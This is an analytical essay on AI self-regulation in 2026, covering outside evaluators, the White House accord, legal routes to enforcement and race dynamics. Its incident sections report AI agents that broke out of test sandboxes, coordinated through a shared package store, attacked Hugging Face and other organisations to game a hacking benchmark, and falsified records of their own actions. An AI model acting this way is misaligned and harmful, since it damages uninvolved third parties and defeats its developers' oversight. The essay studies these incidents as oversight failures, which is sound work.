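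Outside testing has also spread. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. This went beyond the 2023 promise to test models before release, because it covered internal models, which can be dangerous even if they are never released.

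Some outside scrutiny of Anthropic has had practical results. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the risks of automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

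About a month after Amodei promised embedded evaluators, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

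Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a debatable choice by that standard, because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude.

Even a company without a veto can limit what METR publishes. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had let METR share its main conclusions freely but had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence.

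Trust in METR's work should depend on its independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. The comparison is fair, but METR would be harder to replace than a financial auditor because few people outside AI companies can do its work.

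Anthropic's newest commitments, including a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one, are too recent to count as kept or broken. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes text that describes the wait as an experiment. The wait covers only models that advance the frontier, and only research aimed at making future models more capable, so Anthropic could use a new model for safety research immediately. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the offer grossly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add 84 days in total.

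Anthropic's other step is to delay its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that this moves the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Embedded evaluators could confirm both steps if Anthropic let them see the training records. The delay also shows that the February policy has not stopped Anthropic from slowing down, although the company now decides case by case whether to do so.

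### The White House accord since September

The government acted first to put the accord into practice. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force also told the companies to report incidents, which the accord does not require, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

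The companies agreed to their first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, more than two months after signing. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board oversight is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

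These dates make the accord easier to check, but as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord doesn't answer the question.

Anthropic has taken the clearest individual step, and it cited the accord when it announced its evaluators. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to the December and January dates. A named auditor or a completed board review would be better evidence of action than that agreement. The six companies start from very different positions:

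| Signatory | Score on the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Grade in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Took part in METR's early 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | Yes |
| Google | 77% | C | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Did not sign | F | No |

Nvidia's score needs some allowance, because several of the 2023 promises suited model developers better than a company that mainly sells chips. That allowance doesn't apply to xAI, which develops models. xAI has done little voluntarily, so it will be a useful test of whether the accord can change such a company's behavior.

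### When a promise acquires legal force

The general law against deception can give a voluntary promise some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects a purchase. Snapchat had voluntarily promised that its messages would disappear, and it settled after the commission charged in 2014 that recipients could easily save them.

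The same reasoning would cover an AI company's false claim to have hired an auditor. It would be harder to apply to a promise the company made sincerely and later withdrew in public. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now one of the task force's vice chairs. He will know what the signatories promised, but a suit against one of them would draw attention to the failure of an accord he helps to oversee.

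States can bring similar cases, and California has begun by suing OpenAI, though its allegations are unproven. SB 53 also gives California a more direct route, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

A company can dispute what it promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and called the wording ambiguous.

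A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it has some choice about which promises to include. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so California probably could not have enforced the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February.

Shareholders can also sue over false statements. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material falsehoods in its prospectus even if it did not mean to deceive. For later statements, investors must prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. Courts usually dismiss claims about general statements of commitment to safety, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on them, but a statement that evaluators have employee-like access is specific enough to be proved false.

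Disclosing risks also protects the company. Basu reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," so an investor could hardly complain later that the company had hidden them. Securities law compensates people who lost money on their shares, so a hospital that shut down because of a cyberattack by an AI agent would have to sue under another law.

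## The incidents of 2026 and what followed from them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into the computers of organizations unrelated to their tasks. The largest and best-documented attack was by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It began inside OpenAI, which set its own rules for testing, and led state and European officials to use their existing powers. The attack is therefore a test of both self-regulation and Trump's claim that the government already has enough power over AI companies.

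### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. When the attack began, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into assigned software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to find out the most they could do.

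The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they used flaws in the same store to reach the internet.

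METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with safeguards, also took part.

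The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions.

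The agents got into Hugging Face with login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, then exploited unknown flaws in its software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging platform. They altered a private code repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's own software, but it never reached the working product. They used a customer's application on the cloud service Modal as a base for the attack, and stored files in an account at another organization, which OpenAI did not name.

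The measurable harm was small for an intrusion this deep, but the agents' records are more worrying. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and kept going. Another decided it should not harm real systems and stopped, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, but its refusal did not stop the hundreds that stayed. A developer that trains most copies of a model to behave well may still have a problem if the rest can find and recruit one another.

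The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for both voluntary and legal oversight, because auditors and regulators would rely on the same kind of record.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its two accounts, read together, give this sequence:

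| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents during a training run | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet by an unintended route | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software store | Staff followed up an alert, traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
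| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked known routes |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face |
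| 21 July | | Told the public |

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced that it had been attacked and that it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which helped the companies see that they were investigating the same event.

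OpenAI then disclosed its role within about a day. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But the disclosure came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, when the public already knew that someone had broken in.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that would probably have caught the agents earlier. It used them to read its models' chains of thought in many training runs, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had a reason to turn off the safeguards that block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do, but that reason does not apply to monitors, which can watch a model without limiting it.

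OpenAI attributes the missed warnings to poor escalation. It wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article carried by Business Standard, describes a more deliberate failure. Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

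Independent researchers also told the Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages, its code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that the company at first ignored their reports. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster, according to a Chinese account of the Times article (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

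David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned soon afterwards. He argued in The Atlantic that the company's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The July sequence fits his criticism well. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents found new flaws within about a day.

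### How independent the investigation was

Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail. OpenAI also let the two METR researchers and their colleague from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises, which no rule required either. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and planned repairs. The outside report therefore covers what the agents did, while the account of OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI itself. The company could remove any information that was not already public, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report notes otherwise.

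METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A bank examiner would not face this pressure, because examiners can count on returning. METR stands by its conclusions.

### Incidents elsewhere

A day before admitting to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a separate case in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. By late September, according to the Times report that 杨 summarizes, there had been more than ten incidents of concern at OpenAI. The company's systems had tried without instruction to break into several organizations, including US government websites. In other cases they had hidden errors, invented data or uploaded files to the public internet without permission. Bot Mutiny's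 running list of these cases includes access to a Medicare portal.

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. Google and Meta also reported that models had escaped from tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a common pattern, in which a model facing a cybersecurity test tries to cheat and breaks into another company's network, sometimes by impersonating a person. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehavior across the major companies. These totals can't be compared fairly between companies, because a developer that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will seem to have more incidents than one that does neither.

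The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published its own incident report about unsanctioned behavior during cyber testing, so handing the tests to a public agency would not by itself keep the agents contained. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security controls alone would prevent further attacks as agents become more capable.

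### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

The institute also tested whether OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave the same way. It asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install and trust. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2 percent of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The model invented false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

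That figure is not a forecast of how often the released model will attack someone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks touched no real system. The institute had also turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which suggests that such protections matter a great deal.

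In August, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and promised to train its models to stop safely when a task was impossible. A month later, the institute found that the newer GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The training may have come too late to affect GPT-6 Astra, but in that case OpenAI was depending on the outer safeguards to contain it.

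### What OpenAI did in response

The most severe consequences so far were OpenAI's own decisions. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model behind the attack and locked away its weights. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. By the end of September OpenAI had said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

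OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have stopped the test if the alert had counted as serious enough.

These are real sacrifices, and they weaken the argument that a company under commercial pressure will never slow down. But they came after a public embarrassment, and OpenAI alone decides when they end.

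### What governments did

California acted early, opening an investigation in August and later filing the suit over unsafe testing. Florida asked for more than California had when its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, went to a state court in Highlands County on 28 September. He asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. He sought roughly the control that Republican leaders in Washington had declined to legislate.

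Uthmeier's motion rests awkwardly on consumer-protection law. It belongs to a case he filed on 1 June, more than a month before the attack, which accuses OpenAI of encouraging young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that the motion added the newer incidents, including hacked servers and intrusions into government websites. A judge could accept that ChatGPT harms teenagers and still doubt that this justifies controls on unreleased research models. OpenAI also faces a separate Florida inquiry. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that this inquiry had widened to include possible criminal charges.

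The European Commission has moved more slowly, but it is acting under a law written for AI. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked the two companies for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing" the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

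Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the attacks happened during internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. Timing may also be disputed. The agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the Act's duties had already applied for almost a year.

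At the federal level, the White House accord's clause against unintended hacking and the task force's instruction to report incidents came closest to a response.

### Does existing law suffice?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, fits this case poorly because it mainly punishes people who break into a computer on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company had the required intent, but the evidence suggests carelessness. Negligence law fits the facts better, but a victim would have to be willing to sue, and any award would be proportional to the damage, which was small.

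California's SB 53 comes closer, since it covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. But it excludes behavior during a test designed to bring it out, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers a hacking test with the safeguards off. The state could answer that the test was meant to produce attacks on assigned software, not on OpenAI's network.

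Even a clear duty to report might not have helped Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started on 27 June, when staff traced the suspicious activity to the test, the report would have been due on 12 July, but the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. The state office that receives such reports also has no power to stop a test. To prevent this attack, someone with that power would have had to know about the June alert and take it more seriously than OpenAI's responders did. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed could learn of such alerts, and a government power to halt training or testing would allow officials to act on them.

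Defenders of the present system still have a good case. Hugging Face caught the intruders, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within about a day of making the connection. OpenAI also published its mistakes in more detail than California law requires, paid for repairs and delayed valuable research. The damage was limited, and prosecutors and regulators in three jurisdictions found laws they could try to use. Heavy penalties might also lead companies to watch their agents less closely or tell outsiders less.

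Critics can describe the same events differently. Staff saw warning signs in May and June, two employees raised the alarm, and OpenAI continued testing without monitors it already owned. It told the public only after its victim had, and then decided what investigators could examine. None of the cases in California, Florida or Brussels is known to have produced a penalty by early December.

The critics have the better argument about prevention, because no existing American law required OpenAI to stop the tests in June. The dispute over disclosure is harder to settle. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found traces leading back to OpenAI, so a cover-up might well have failed. Incidents that nobody outside a company noticed would be a fairer test. If an auditor compared the companies' internal logs with their public statements and found few serious omissions,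 that would be strong evidence for self-regulation. The logs would have to be complete, which is one reason METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have the worst independently investigated.

The emails that the Times saw also matter because they may show whether OpenAI's executives understood the danger. If they didn't, faster escalation may be enough to fix the problem. If they did and kept going to meet a release date, the company could also set aside its new procedures to meet the next deadline. A court can order OpenAI to produce the emails, so the California and Florida cases may show what the executives knew even if the states lose.

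Repeating the British tests on later models, with the safeguards on as well as off, would show whether OpenAI's repairs have worked. The courts will decide how much the old laws cover. If a Florida judge orders outside controls on OpenAI's research, or the Commission imposes a fine that stands despite the argument about the research exemption, Trump's claim will look stronger. If both attempts fail because the attack happened during a test, developers will know that the law hardly covers the stage at which their models have done the most damage.

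## Whether competitors can restrain themselves without law

When employees complained about poor monitoring, OpenAI's executives cited release dates. Companies choose such dates partly by watching their rivals, so when one hurries, the others have a reason to hurry too. A simple game shows how companies that would all prefer to go slower can end up racing.

### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. The numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, counting profit, reputation and its wish to avoid a disaster. A's number comes first in each cell.

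| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A gets 2 more by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 3 each, although each would have gotten 6 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in one without being reckless or unusually greedy.

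A penalty reverses the result if a company that races expects to lose more than 2. Suppose a regulator catches half of all racers and fines them 5, for an expected penalty of 2.5. Racing alone is now worth 5.5, less than the 6 from slowing when the other company slows. Racing against another racer is worth 0.5, less than the 1 from slowing alone. Each company does better by slowing no matter what the other does, and if both slow, neither pays the fine.

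With a one-in-two chance of detection, any fine above 4 is enough. If the regulator catches only one racer in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which is more than twice what a company could gain by winning. Many companies could not pay that. This is one reason to want embedded evaluators, who would make detection more likely and so allow a much smaller fine.

### Penalties that need no statute

A defender of self-regulation can reply that it doesn't matter who imposes the penalty. If a company that races expects to lose more than 2 in customers, staff or lawsuits, it will slow down without any new law.

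In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that established industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures. But they credit government regulation as well as liability, self-regulation and the market, so the drug industry does not show that private penalties work on their own. All three worked at OpenAI at the time and thought these incentives were weaker for AI than for most industries.

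Customers can punish carelessness only if they can recognize it. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This admission does not help a buyer judge whether a competitor's safeguards are better. Much of the harm may also fall on people who bought nothing. OpenAI's customers had no part in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and most of them had no reason to stop using ChatGPT afterwards.

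Employees know much more than outsiders. A researcher who sees a company skip a precaution can object, resign or tell the public, as some did in 2026, and good researchers are hard to replace. These responses are probably the most effective private penalty in this industry. However, employees who hold shares also profit when their company gets ahead.

Lawsuits deter companies less well as the possible damage grows. Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the expected damage. Insurance might fill the gap, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect the company before covering it. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially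 the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### What the simple game leaves out

Trust does not change A's choice in the game above. If A thinks that B will slow with probability p, slowing gives A an expected payoff of 6p + (1 − p), or 1 + 5p. Racing gives 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p. Racing is better by 2 at every value of p, so A would race even if it were certain that B would slow.

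Now suppose racing alone is worth only 5, perhaps because A's directors fear an accident. Racing then gives A 3 + 2p, and slowing is better whenever p is above two-thirds. Each company will then slow if it is confident enough that the other will too. Askell and colleagues list trust among five things that make cooperation more likely. The other four change the payoffs. Companies cooperate more readily if they gain more by slowing together, lose less by slowing alone, gain less by racing alone, or suffer more by racing together.

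Much of the dispute depends on which version is closer to the truth. Executives who believe their own warnings should not value winning alone at 8, so a reliable way to check on one another may be enough to restrain them. Executives who think the danger is small, or that their own company would handle it better than anyone else, will need a penalty.

Companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down until it catches the other racing, then races in every later round. A company that races now gets 8 once and 3 in each later round, instead of 6 every time. It will prefer to slow down if it values each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before. If it can hide its racing for two rounds, that threshold rises to about 63 percent.

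The best theoretical argument for self-regulation is that AI companies interact repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues think one-round games make cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. A company far enough ahead would have little reason to fear retaliation. Recursive self-improvement could therefore remove the main reason to expect rivals to restrain themselves when restraint mattered most.

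In the simple game, each company also has a clear choice. Real companies can cut their safety work gradually, sometimes without realizing what they are giving up, and a rival may be unable to tell whether they have broken an agreement.

The numbers include the public's losses only where a company cares about them. If both companies were content to race because most of the harm would fall on other people, the public would still need protection even though the companies would have no dilemma to solve.

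A rival that isn't bound by any rules can worsen the outcome even for companies that keep their promises. If a third developer overtakes two that have slowed down, each of the two may end up with a payoff closer to 1 than to 6. China is the usual example of such a rival. National laws and voluntary pacts both have this weakness, though companies can abandon a pact more quickly.

### More competitors and closer races

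*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity," which is how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team is indifferent to who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

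When ability varies over the same range as care and enmity is 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 percent for five, if no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. For two teams that know each other's abilities, the chance rises to 67 percent. Halving enmity lowers that to 42 percent.

The leader's care also depends on the size of its lead. When everyone's ability is known, care equals the lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, halving the lead halves the leader's care. This is worrying because the top American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

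In the model, knowledge of rivals' ability can also be dangerous, because a team that learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This seems to count against openness about ability rather than openness in general. The model's teams have no way to make agreements, so they would gain nothing by checking one another's precautions. In practice, an evaluator could confirm that a company's safeguards work without revealing how far its research has advanced. METR's redacted report on Anthropic only partly did this, since METR still published an estimate of the company's speed-up.

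The percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with a single prize, while Askell and colleagues think AI companies may keep competing indefinitely. A company that comes second may do well, because it can copy the leader and avoid the leader's mistakes. When being first is less of an advantage, companies gain less by skimping on safety.

### The race to the top

In Amodei's race to the top, companies copy a careful rival to win recruits. Customers, publicity and published safety techniques can also lead them to copy it. In the game's terms, recruits and customers impose the private penalty on companies that lag on safety. But Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real."

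Amodei's theory conflicts with one result in *Racing to the Precipice*. In most versions of that model, an additional team raises the risk, and Anthropic was an additional team when its founders left OpenAI. Amodei can correctly answer that the model has no way for one team to make another more careful. But he admits a related difficulty, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Anthropic's success therefore speeds up its rivals as well as giving it influence over them.

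The record so far suggests that the theory works for practices that require little sacrifice from a company. Safety frameworks went from one company to about a dozen in a little over two years, and the White House accord took up outside assessment soon after Anthropic offered to host evaluators. But several developers have weakened their promises to pause. Adopting a framework is a small burden compared with losing a few good recruits, whereas a company that pauses could lose its place in the market. Recruits and customers can persuade a company to adopt a practice only if they are worth more to it than what it would give up.

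The race to the top also depends on at least one company keeping higher standards than the others. A company that drops a safety practice alone will look bad beside its rivals, but if they all drop it, recruits have nowhere better to go.

Anthropic's finances give some idea of how strong the commercial pressure is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, which the company says it needs to avoid losing to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators but would not otherwise pace its work unless the whole industry did. The game predicts this, yet about a month after the filing, Anthropic accepted a small disadvantage alone by adopting its 14-day wait and delaying its next model.

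Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth slow by the company's standards and connects it with a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. If he is right, falling behind for a few months can slow sales growth. But this does not prove that Anthropic must keep releasing models to keep its revenue. Customers disliked three of its recent releases, so releasing more models was not enough. A company that grows 45 percent in a bad quarter can also probably survive a pause of several weeks.

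Anthropic's spending plans give it a stronger reason not to slow down. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must grow quickly to pay for that, and a long delay would put that growth at risk.

The company's legal structure gives it more freedom to accept such losses than most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors could not easily force them to speed up. This structure protects the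 founders' ability to slow down, but it does not require them to do so, and competitors would not have to follow.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The companies could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, with a payment due from any that cheats, but American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most blatant kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

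A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust rule. Rivals can usually share warnings about security flaws or agree on common test methods. An agreement among rivals not to train or release better models for six months is legally riskier, because it limits what customers can buy and leaves them no faster supplier to switch to.

Good intentions may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court replied that competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would therefore do better to argue that common safety standards make customers more willing to buy. That argument would be harder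 to make for a delay meant mainly to protect people other than their customers.

Officials also have a historical reason to suspect agreements among rivals to move at the same speed, which can also slow down safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting it.

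For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts what the law should do about a joint slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common answer was that ordinary antitrust principles could handle genuine cooperation on safety, but guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One expert cited the engineers' case and objected to any test that let officials accept less competition in exchange for safety. Another thought the developers had already shown that their incentives were inadequate, and preferred regulation in advance.

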